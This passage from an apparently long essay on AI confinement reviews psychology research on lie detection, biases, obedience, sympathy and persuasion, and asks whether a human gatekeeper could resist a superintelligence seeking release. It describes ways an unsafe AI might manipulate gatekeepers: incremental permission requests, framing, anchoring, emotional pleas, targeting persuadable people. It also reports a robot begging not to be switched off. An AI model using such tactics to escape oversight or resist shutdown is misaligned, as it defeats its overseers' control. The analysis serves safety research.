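The policy has costs, and Alexander admitted some of them. He follows it only for notoriously deceptive kinds of argument in fields he knows little about. He thought people who never learn it are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. A law student's comment on the repost illustrates both sides with *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. The student found the arguments of nearly everyone involved very convincing. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student also considered Butler wrong about everything else, so his stubbornness may be a poor model for a judge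 who has to decide many cases.

Alexander could rely on archaeologists who had spent their careers on the subject, but no profession has spent decades learning which superintelligences to trust, and a persuasive system might also convince any experts a gatekeeper consulted. The policy also works best against conclusions that sound strange, so a system that asks for one ordinary-looking permission at a time may never make the gatekeeper suspicious.

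### Whether argument favours the truth

Alexander was more hopeful about argument in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He called violence and rhetoric "symmetric weapons" because they work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. Logical debate is asymmetric because logic "can only prove things that are true", so under ideal conditions the side that is right can present stronger evidence and cite more experts. If that holds for AIs, a gatekeeper who sticks to reasoned debate gives honest systems an advantage.

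He allowed that the ideal conditions might never occur, and even his minimum standards for a real debate are hard to meet with a boxed AI. Both people must want to be there, listen to each other, stick to the subject, and be free to look up simple facts without pressure to score points. A gatekeeper could arrange most of that. But they must also be looking for the truth together, as people of roughly equal intelligence who accept that the other may correct them. An unsafe system isn't looking for the truth with the gatekeeper, and a superintelligence is far more intelligent than the gatekeeper. The asymmetry may still hold in a weaker form when these standards aren't met, but experiments are needed to find out.

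Alexander later raised a more basic doubt himself. In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019) he asked whether rational debate inherently leads people astray on some issues, such as customs that work although the people who follow them can't explain why. Tukanoans in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash bitter manioc, then leave the fibre for two days before baking it, which protects them from cyanide poisoning. Someone who demanded a reason for every step might hear none, skip the wait and slowly poison their family. A clever system could similarly win a fair-seeming argument for dropping a security rule if the rule's author left years ago and nobody remembers the attack it was meant to stop.

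*Asymmetric institution*, a short page on a personal wiki, adds that people's beliefs don't steadily become more accurate as they reason about a topic. Someone may start with a sound rule of thumb, abandon it after some thought, and see why it was sound only after much more. A system that controls the conversation could end it when the gatekeeper is most wrong.

Even a real advantage for truth might be too small for a listener to identify the truth in one conversation. Alexander compared perceiving truth to detecting a faint signal in a hurricane, and hoped that a thousand trustworthy people could average their readings. Suppose an argument convinces the gatekeeper 55% of the time when its conclusion is true and 45% when it is false. Starting from a 30% belief that a system is safe, the gatekeeper would need 28 independent, convincing arguments in a row to reach 99%. Arguments from the same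 system aren't independent, because whatever allowed it to make the first one convincing would probably help with the rest.

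## Biases and emotions in laboratory experiments

Even a perfect Bayesian gets limited help from a speaker with a stake in the outcome, and real people also make mistakes that a perfect Bayesian would not. Psychologists have measured those mistakes for decades. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) tried to apply their results to threats to humanity's survival. He explained that people judge by heuristics, quick methods that usually give good approximate answers but also produce systematic errors, or biases.

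He wrote the chapter for people who estimate risks, and it doesn't consider anyone trying to mislead them. A gatekeeper may face a speaker who causes errors on purpose. Some of these errors would make the gatekeeper worse at telling safe systems from unsafe ones, but fewer would weaken a firm decision to refuse.

### Telling lies from truths

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

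Suppose that 30 of 100 systems are safe and that all 100 claim to be. A gatekeeper with this accuracy would believe about 18 of the safe ones and 37 of the unsafe ones. Only about 33% of the systems it believed would be safe, compared with 30% of all the systems. This is a serious problem if the gatekeeper has to tell safe systems from unsafe ones, but not if it only has to refuse them.

Average accuracy at detecting lies rarely strayed far from 54%, whatever the setting. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals did no better than ordinary people when judging the same messages. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, a follow-up by the same researchers found that the best individual scores, about 75%, were no higher than lucky guessing would produce.

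Several of Bond and DePaulo's comparisons are relevant to a gatekeeper. People who read transcripts did about as well at detecting lies as those who heard or watched the speaker, so a text channel may not reduce the gatekeeper's accuracy much. Prepared lies were slightly easier to miss. People also rated a speaker as more honest when they were talking with the speaker than when they were only observing, which is a reason to let someone other than the gatekeeper read the logs.

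Practice may not make people much better at spotting lies, because the signs are so faint. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) found that people mostly rely on the right cues, but liars and truth-tellers behave only slightly differently.

In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014), the communication researcher Timothy Levine explains why people tend to believe others. They presume that others are honest until something makes them suspicious. This usually serves them well, since most communication is honest, but it leaves them open to an occasional lie. Levine says on his website that researchers have tested and replicated all the theory's major claims. Chris Street's rival theory is that people use whatever information they have, and rely on what is usual in a given setting when the speaker provides little. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street agree that the two theories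 make many of the same predictions about behaviour.

A gatekeeper who has heard the warnings about superintelligence would probably not assume that a system asking for release is honest. Assuming honesty by default is more dangerous in routine work, when the gatekeeper has accepted hundreds of good answers and nothing about the next one looks odd.

Levine's theory puts more weight on what people say and its context than on how they behave while saying it. In another 2014 paper, he and several colleagues tested experts who could question the suspect. Students played a trivia game with a chance to cheat, and an experienced interrogator then interviewed them. The interrogator correctly judged whether each of the 33 students had cheated. Five other experts were right in 97.8% of 89 interviews. So human accuracy at detecting lies can exceed 54%. But these interviewers knew exactly how a student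 could have cheated, and could press for a confession. A gatekeeper may not know what an unsafe system would be hiding, and has little reason to expect it to confess.

### Errors about facts and probabilities

Repetition makes statements seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate plausible statements on a seven-point scale in three sessions, two weeks apart. Average ratings of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of new ones stayed flat. Many later experiments replicated this, and in 2015 Fazio and colleagues showed that repetition can raise belief even in statements that contradict what people already know. A system that mentions its own safety in every conversation might therefore gain a little trust. But the effect is small, and colleagues who repeat warnings about the system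 would benefit from it too.

Framing changes a choice by describing the same facts differently. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result, but only 22% did when they were told that 400 would die. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 findings with more than 6,000 people and found the framing effect again, at about half its original size. An AI system could likewise report that a design passed 97% of its checks, or that it failed 3%.

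Tversky and Kahneman also demonstrated anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. As Yudkowsky recounts, the median estimate was 25% among people who saw a low number and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy made no difference. Many Labs found larger anchoring effects than the original ones. An AI that opens a discussion with "I put the risk at one in a million" might lower the gatekeeper's own estimate, even if the gatekeeper doesn't believe the figure.

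Overconfidence may matter most for release decisions. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give on being right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1 (about 99% confidence), they were right only 73% of the time. At 1,000 to 1, they were right 81% of the time. If a gatekeeper were equally overconfident, more than a quarter of releases under a rule requiring 99% confidence would be mistaken.

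Part of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues found in 1991 that the overconfidence largely disappeared when they drew questions at random from a familiar subject, such as the sizes of German cities, instead of choosing questions likely to mislead people. An unsafe system that controls the conversation would presumably choose the questions most likely to mislead the gatekeeper.

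Yudkowsky also warned about reassurances that depend on many claims. People overestimate the chance that several likely things will all happen, and they find a story more convincing when it has more detail, even though each added detail makes it less likely to be true. If a safety argument needs seven independent claims to hold, each with a probability of 90%, the argument has about a 48% chance of being sound.

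All these findings threaten discrimination. None of them shows that a person who has decided to refuse will say "yes".

### Obedience and escalating commitment

Stanley Milgram's experiments come closer to testing refusal, because many of his volunteers plainly wanted to stop but didn't. At Yale University in 1961 and 1962, an experimenter told each volunteer to give another person a stronger electric shock after every mistake. The other person was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the baseline version, 25 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts, although they could hear screaming from the next room. Psychiatrists who read the plan had predicted a rate about 500 times lower.

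Milgram's famous obedience figure comes from one of 23 versions of his experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 of them in *Meta-Milgram* and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants in the teacher role gave the maximum shock. The rate depended heavily on the situation.

| Version | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Baseline | 25 of 40 |
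| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Teacher chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 |
| Experimenter says stop, learner says continue | 0 of 20 |

The last version, which Haslam and colleagues left out of their total, most closely resembles a well-run confinement. The person on the other side asked the volunteer to go on, the authority in the room said no, and all 20 volunteers stopped. So obedience can strengthen a refusal when the gatekeeper's employer has ordered it. Obedience becomes a danger when the employer wants the system released, or when the gatekeeper comes to treat the AI as the authority. Even then, volunteers obeyed a recorded voice less than an authority in the room.

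Modern replications support the first part of Milgram's result. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?* explains that Jerry Burger got round the ethical objections in 2009 by stopping everyone at 150 volts, when the learner first cried out to be released. He chose that point because 79% of the people who continued past it in Milgram's data went on to the end. Burger found that 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues reported 90% in Poland, with a lower maximum shock. Neither study shows how many people would go to 450 volts today.

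Researchers also disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram settled on the explanation that people stop seeing themselves as responsible for their actions, which *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* describes as increasingly unconvincing. Another possibility is that they believed in the science and wanted to help it. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) tested this with an online task. People followed unpleasant instructions for longer when they thought they were advancing neuroscience rather than social science in two studies, but not in a third. If this second explanation is right, a gatekeeper would be most at risk from an AI that offers a cause they already believe in, such as curing a disease.

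Another explanation is that people tend to continue what they have started. Milgram's shocks rose in steps of 15 volts, so each step looked much like the one before. Barry Staw studied a related tendency, escalating commitment, in 1976. Business students played executives who split research money between two divisions of a company. Students who had chosen a division themselves and then learned that it was failing gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. When someone else had made the choice, students gave the failing division about $9 million. Many Labs replicated a simpler, related effect: people are keener to attend a football match in freezing weather if they paid for the ticket.

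A gatekeeper who has personally approved ten small extensions of a system's access may find the eleventh hard to refuse, since refusing would suggest that the first ten were mistakes. Commitment can also make refusing easier, because someone who has refused publicly for a year has a reputation to protect.

### Sympathy and other feelings

The critics also claim that an AI could win its release by appealing to the gatekeeper's feelings. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) ran one of the most relevant experiments, described in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that a hidden experimenter controlled. They planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A voice over a loudspeaker then told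 them they could switch the robot off if they liked.

The robot begged 43 participants not to switch it off and said it was scared of the dark that might follow. Thirteen of them (30%) left it on, compared with only one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who switched off the objecting robot took 10 seconds on average to try, while those with the silent robot took about 5.

The robot's earlier friendliness made no significant difference to whether people switched it off. Half the participants had met a chatty version that joked and talked about its birthday, and the other half a businesslike one. People hesitated longest when the businesslike robot pleaded, perhaps because the plea was unexpected. Pity was only one reason people gave for leaving the robot on. Some said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will, while others were curious about what it would do next,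 worried about doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had a choice.

Thirty participants, 70% of those who heard the plea, still tried to switch the robot off, though nobody had given them a reason to. Leaving it on had no downside for them and required no action. A gatekeeper, by contrast, knows why the AI is confined and has to act to release it. The experiment is therefore less relevant to the decision to release a system than to the gatekeeper's readiness to shut one down. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan to smash the machine at the first sign of trouble depends on that readiness.

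Earlier experiments suggest that people can feel sympathy for a machine and still follow instructions to hurt it. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and others repeated Milgram's study with a robot as the learner. The participants showed compassion and discomfort, but all of them went to the maximum voltage. In another study, everyone who was told to destroy a small robot with a hammer did so. In a third, people who watched a video of someone torturing a toy dinosaur became physically agitated and said they were concerned for it, but they did not have to make any decisions.

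One explanation for these feelings is the "media equation" of Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who argued that people automatically treat machines with a few human features as if they were people. Language and turn-taking may be enough to trigger this, even over a text channel. But the habit may fade as people become familiar with a kind of machine. In a classic experiment, people were polite to a computer that asked for feedback on itself. Evelien Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with a desktop computer and found no such politeness.

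Chatbots may bring the effect back more strongly. When Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 Americans, 67% thought that ChatGPT might have at least some capacity for conscious experience, and heavier users tended to attribute more of this capacity to it. This gives some support to Brown's old prediction that an AI could argue that it is a person. But respondents risked nothing by answering, so the survey doesn't show what they would risk on the chatbot's behalf.

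Gratitude may be a bigger problem than pity. Yudkowsky's chapter describes an experiment by Finucane and colleagues (2000) on the affect heuristic, the habit of judging things by whether they feel good or bad. When people read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits, they also judged it less risky, although they had read nothing about its risks. Time pressure made the effect stronger. A confined AI that produces a cure each month could therefore seem safer with each one, even if its usefulness is no evidence of its aims. But a frightened gatekeeper may judge a useful system more dangerous than it is and refuse it.

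### Whether intelligence, expertise or training protects people

Intelligent people may be less protected from bias than they expect. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described several common biases to students and asked how prone they and other people were to them. Most thought other people were more prone, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Students who scored higher on cognitive tests had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots, and students with smaller blind spots were no better at avoiding the biases. An intelligent gatekeeper's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they will judge well.

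Experts can be badly wrong too. Yudkowsky cites a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none did. In another study, physicians gave some patients an average 88% chance of having pneumonia, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it. Weather forecasters, by contrast, are often very well calibrated. They make similar predictions every day and soon find out whether they were right. A gatekeeper would get that kind of feedback on small tasks, but not on whether a superintelligence is safe to release.

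Knowledge may make some errors worse. Taber and Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students argued more against the ones they disliked, and the politically knowledgeable did this most. Dan Kahan and colleagues later reported something similar about numerical skill. They gave people a table of results described either as a trial of a skin cream or as data on gun control. People who were good with numbers read the skin-cream table more accurately, but on gun control they did so mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. So it remains unclear whether skill makes people more biased, but there is little sign that it makes them less so.

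A gatekeeper who strongly wants to refuse will find flaws in any argument for release, so motivated reasoning would help the gatekeeper refuse but make it harder to tell good arguments from bad ones.

Training helps somewhat. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) taught people about six biases, using either a video or a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback. The games reduced bias by roughly a third or more immediately, and by about a quarter or more two months later. The videos reduced it by about a fifth or more both times. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) then tested whether people used such training when nobody reminded them of it. They gave 290 graduate students a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned about its seals. Students who happened to take the training before the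 case were less likely to choose the equivalent of launching.

Other training has had similarly partial results. In an older experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. After feedback and a long explanation of overconfidence, the share of right answers outside their ranges fell from 34% to 19%, but it should have been 2%. Street describes the gains from lie-detection training as modest. Such gains would help in a hospital or an intelligence agency, but a gatekeeper may need to be right tens of thousands of times in a row. The trainers also chose which biases to teach, and an AI could exploit a different one.

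### From laboratory errors to a gatekeeper's mistakes

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that researchers had already tried the obvious ways to make these biases disappear, and that the results were robust. Psychologists have since discovered that many published findings in their field are not robust. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and got statistically significant results in only 36% of the replications, compared with 97% of the original studies.

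Yudkowsky was largely right about anchoring and framing, the effects most central to his chapter. Both have held up in large replications. Some of his supporting examples look weaker. He cited a 1998 study in which a sign limiting shoppers to 12 cans of soup led them to buy more. Its lead author, Brian Wansink, announced his resignation from Cornell University in 2018 after the university found that he had committed academic misconduct, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. The soup result may still be true, but it needs independent confirmation before it can count as evidence.

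Several famous replication failures concern "priming". If priming worked well, an AI might steer a gatekeeper with words they barely noticed. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences containing words about old age. Doyen and colleagues (2012) timed walkers with infrared sensors and could not reproduce the effect. Many Labs found no sign that a glimpse of the American flag made people more conservative, or that a picture of money made them more favourable to the existing social system.

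Ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use, also failed to replicate. It would have supported the fear that a long conversation could wear down a gatekeeper's self-control. Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested it in 23 laboratories with about 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Their tasks lasted only minutes, so the result is weak evidence about a gatekeeper after months of pressure. But the evidence for covert control of behaviour has generally held up worse than the evidence for ordinary errors of judgement.

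Gigerenzer's deeper objection is that many supposed biases are sensible rules in the settings where people normally use them. A number that someone mentions before asking for an estimate is usually relevant, and a doctor who describes an operation by its survival rate is often hinting that it is a good idea. He also argues that some errors come from the way experimenters present information. In a 1995 study he ran with Ulrich Hoffrage, people correctly answered 16% of problems requiring Bayes's rule when they saw percentages, and 46% when they saw counts such as "8 out of 10 women".

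This is a good defence of human reasoning in general, and it gives gatekeepers a practical tip, which is to convert every percentage into a count. But it is less reassuring about a confined superintelligence. A rule that works because most speakers are cooperative can fail badly with an uncooperative one, and the superintelligence would choose the numbers, the wording and the order of topics.

Producing an average error is also very different from making a particular person do a particular thing. In the disease problem, a change of wording moved about 50 people in 100 from one option to the other, but both options had the same expected result and nobody had committed to either beforehand. Effects also tend to shrink outside the laboratory. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared academic studies of "nudges", small changes in how organisations present choices, with all the trials run by two large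 American nudge units. The academic studies reported an average increase of 8.7 percentage points in the targeted behaviour, compared with 1.4 in the nudge units' trials.

Critics can rightly answer that these experiments give everyone the same simple treatment, whereas a superintelligence could study one gatekeeper for months and combine many methods. But the bias experiments don't test what such an AI could do. Yudkowsky himself warned against using psychology as a shortcut, and advised readers who suspect someone of a bias to show first that the person has the facts wrong.

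Laboratory experiments can't show that a gatekeeper is reliable either. If 3,000 people faced some form of pressure and none gave way, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that it was below one in 50,000, researchers would need about 150,000 trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to the kind of pressure they had tested.

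## Evidence that people are hard to persuade

Research on persuasion finds that deliberate attempts to change people's minds often have very little effect. Defenders of human judgement can cite this against the many errors of judgement that psychologists have catalogued. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at France's national research centre, makes this case most fully. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) and his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that people judge what others tell them fairly well, and that when they err, they usually believe too little.

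### How people check what they hear

Mercier's argument builds on *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010), which he co-wrote. The paper proposed that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. People benefit greatly from what others tell them, but a speaker's interests rarely match a listener's exactly, so someone who believed everything would be easy to exploit.

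In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Mercier argued that communication must on average benefit listeners as well as speakers, or listeners would evolve to stop listening. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust one another, generally ignore a person who points to where something is. On this account, humans could safely accept so much information only because they also became good at checking it.

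Even enemies can communicate if the signal is hard to fake. Some gazelles jump on the spot in front of wild dogs, which only a fit animal can do, so the dogs learn which ones would outrun them. A human foetus has no such signal for how much nourishment it needs. The foetus and its mother both produce large amounts of hormones as they compete for resources, and no useful information gets through. A gatekeeper's conversation with a confined AI could resemble either case, depending on whether a safe system can do something that an unsafe one can't.

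According to Mercier, people compare a message with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and evaluate any reasons the speaker gives. Their trust in a speaker can depend on the topic and the situation. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

People can be vigilant and still trust others. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide but pay some attention to where everyone is going. This differs from Levine's theory that people presume honesty until something makes them suspicious. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues ran an experiment that seemed to support the idea that people automatically believe what they are told. They showed people statements about supposed Hopi words,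 such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each was true. People who were distracted while learning that a statement was false tended to remember it as true. But they had no reason to care whether these statements were true. When Hasson and colleagues (2005) used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", they no longer found automatic acceptance.

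Children start checking what they are told at an early age. At 16 months they notice when someone misuses a familiar word, and by two they often contradict statements they think are false. Three-year-olds prefer information from people who are kind and have been right before. By four, children can predict that a dishonest person will give them false information.

These checks help people tell good claims from bad ones, but they don't amount to a policy of refusal. In Mercier's account, their main function is to let people accept more of what they hear. A gatekeeper who is very good at these checks should therefore change their mind when they hear a good enough reason, which the refusal task doesn't allow.

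### Too little weight on advice

Mercier thinks bad beliefs often involve rejecting good information. People who hesitate over vaccines, for example, have usually heard the accurate account and dismissed it.

In a 2000 study by Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger, participants answered factual questions, saw somebody else's estimates, and could then revise their own. They gave their own opinions more weight than the advice, a tendency called egocentric discounting. They also formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

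In later experiments, people typically moved about 30% of the way towards the advice. Someone who dates an event to 1800 and hears an adviser say 1900 would, on average, settle on about 1830. If the two are equally well informed and make independent errors, 1850 would be a better answer.

People who move only 30% of the way toward an adviser's view lose little accuracy when the adviser is about as well informed as they are. Moving halfway would halve their expected squared error, while moving 30% of the way cuts it by 42%. They lose more when the adviser knows far more than they do. If the advice is always exactly right, someone who moves only 30% of the way keeps about half of their original squared error. A gatekeeper with this habit would therefore waste much of what an honest superintelligence could tell them.

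Discounting evidence would help the gatekeeper refuse. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a system is safe, and the system gives them evidence that would justify 99%. If they move only 30% of the way, they reach about 51%, so they would still refuse under a rule that requires 99% confidence. They would reject an unsafe system that made a brilliant but misleading case, but also a safe system with excellent evidence.

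A speaker who expects to be discounted can exaggerate, but only up to a point. Yaniv later found that people give less weight to advice the further it is from their own opinion. The weight also varies around the 30% average from one decision to the next. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people often either kept their own estimate or averaged it with the advice, so a gatekeeper who ignores one piece of advice may be much more open to the next.

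### Good arguments in small groups

People can also change their minds quickly when somebody gives them a good argument. Much of the evidence comes from the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards, such as E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are given the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on its other side, and must choose only the cards they need to turn over to test it. The correct choice is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4, or E alone.

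When Moshman and Geil gave people this task in 1998, 70% to 80% of those who discussed it in small groups solved it, compared with the 10% to 20% who usually solve it alone. Later experiments found smaller but still large improvements. In Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), 9% of individuals and 50% of groups solved it.

In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber said that people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons for their own views, but much more demanding when they evaluate other people's. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, found that most people, including specialists, expect discussion to help less than it does.

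Another possible explanation is that groups just follow whoever sounds most confident. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tested this with 42 students in Paris, who worked on three misleading arithmetic problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. After each problem, the students read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with nothing to show how confident that person had been.

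Students who had the wrong answer switched 45% of the time after reading an argument for the right one, while none of those who had the right answer switched after reading an argument for the wrong one. In further experiments, the least confident people were no more likely to change their minds than the most confident. When people, including ten-year-olds, discussed problems in groups, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident.

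This is the best evidence that people can tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Suppose a gatekeeper accepted 45% of sound safety arguments and 2% of unsound ones. Given 30 safe systems and 70 unsafe ones, they would release 13 or 14 of the safe systems and one or two of the unsafe ones. About 91% of the released systems would be safe, compared with 33% for a gatekeeper who relied on ordinary lie detection. The 2% is a guess, but the experiment was too small to rule it out, because 42 students with three problems each could have read at most 126 arguments.

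People do sometimes follow a confident partner who is wrong. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. In another study, people who were alone in having the right answer often didn't mention it if they felt unsure. A system that always sounds certain might therefore gain an advantage even when the gatekeeper could have worked out the truth.

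The problems in these experiments also had answers that anyone could verify once they saw the reasoning. In one problem, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people think they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But if she is, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her, so the answer is yes. Few arguments that an AI is safe are as easy to check as this one. On questions of judgement, people tend to give more weight to confident speakers.

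Discussion also seems to need some shared purpose. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion improves performance when group members share incentives but disagree. A gatekeeper and an unsafe AI disagree but don't share incentives. Two colleagues arguing about what the AI told them would fit the description better.

### Small effects of political campaigns

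Elections are a large-scale test of what skilled persuaders can do with a lot of money and a strong motive. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 field experiments with nine new ones. In the new experiments, canvassers gave some voters a political message on the doorstep and others an unrelated one. Both groups then answered a survey that seemed unrelated to the visit. This let the researchers measure the effect of a real conversation with a campaign worker.

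"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) gives a best estimate that campaign contact in the last two months of an American general election persuades about one voter in 800. Its most optimistic estimate is one in 175. When the paper adds its own studies, it estimates that personal contact shifted votes by 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Messages that arrived months earlier sometimes had an immediate effect, but it faded before election day.

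Canvassers did much better when voters couldn't rely on party labels. On ballot measures, where people vote on a proposal instead of a candidate, campaigns shifted support by about 3.2 points on average. In a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia, where all the candidates were Democrats, the researchers' partner organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. Kalla and Broockman think general elections are different because voters know which party they prefer and have already heard most of what a campaign could tell them.

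Political advertising has similarly small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people, who watched either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. On average, the campaign advertisements changed a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. In a later field experiment, online advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times had only a small effect on vote share (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022).

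These results apply mainly to gatekeepers with firm instructions to refuse. Such a gatekeeper is a little like a loyal party voter in the last week of a campaign, who knows which side they are on and has already heard the other side's arguments. A gatekeeper who has to judge an unfamiliar system on its merits is more like someone deciding how to vote on a ballot measure, where persuasion works better.

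Even the smallest of these effects could matter for a gatekeeper. In the press release *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Coppock says that small effects could still decide a close election. Voting isn't the same as releasing an AI, but if a gatekeeper can fail only once in 50,000 conversations, one conversion in 800 would be more than 60 times too many.

### How far the evidence applies to a superintelligence

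A small average effect might hide a few people who change their minds completely. Coppock and colleagues looked for large differences in the effect between supporters of different parties, between states, and between kinds of advertisement, and found little sign of them. This makes a large group of easily persuaded people unlikely, but it can't rule out a few such people scattered across the groups.

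Persuaders can sometimes find the people who are open to persuasion. In a brief for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman report that one organisation ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to learn which voters its canvassers could persuade. In one state, choosing voters this way gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than conventional targeting would have. An AI with many gatekeepers might be able to find the persuadable ones in the same way, and an AI with a single gatekeeper could try many approaches on that person.

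Part of Mercier's answer to stories about people who believe absurd things is that they often don't act on those beliefs. An employee who has seen the boss shredding documents will probably be afraid and keep quiet, but people who say the CIA organised the 9/11 attacks tend to say so openly, without seeming to worry that the CIA will kill them. Timandra Harkness, writing about Mercier's book for UnHerd, similarly reports that vocal believers in a flat earth keep this belief separate from the rest of their lives. So a gatekeeper might become convinced that an AI deserves its freedom but still not release it. This is only partly reassuring, because a gatekeeper's job is to make decisions based on their beliefs. The people who gave way in the AI-box games did announce a release, though only in a game.

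People also sometimes abandon their usual caution. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a community of believers where dissent is unwelcome and even a neutral observer struggles to get interviews. The essay suggests such people have moved from vigilance to recklessness. Some gatekeepers might do the same if they came to see the AI's cause as their own.

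Critics can also object that the persuaders in these studies were human. But campaign consultants are professionals with large budgets, so their failures suggest that the audience limits persuasion more than the persuader's skill does. In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier similarly argued that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown, because misinformation was already plentiful and demand limits how much of it people consume. According to the host of his 80,000 Hours interview, Mercier thinks most stories about AI making misinformation radically worse are nonsense. Both arguments concern what the public reads, not what an AI could do in a long private conversation, and they came before much of the experimental evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that today's systems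 can persuade people of falsehoods.

Another reply is that people would adapt. Tom Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that people will trust language models less if the models start spreading made-up facts. That seems plausible for the public, who meet many false claims and eventually learn that some of them are false. It helps less when the first lie a gatekeeper discovers is the one that led them to release the AI.

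These checks rely on clues that a capable speaker might supply, and people use such clues quickly. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, Willis and Todorov (2006) showed people photographs of faces for a tenth of a second, and their judgements of trustworthiness closely matched those of people who had unlimited time. A text channel hides faces, but people look for competence and goodwill in writing too. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that conversational AI may get past people's vigilance without lying or making mistakes, because the process that makes it useful also gives it traits that bypass the usual checks. This is a proposal, not an experimental result, but it fits the gatekeeper's situation well, because a superintelligence would be competent and so would pass a check on competence whether or not it was safe.

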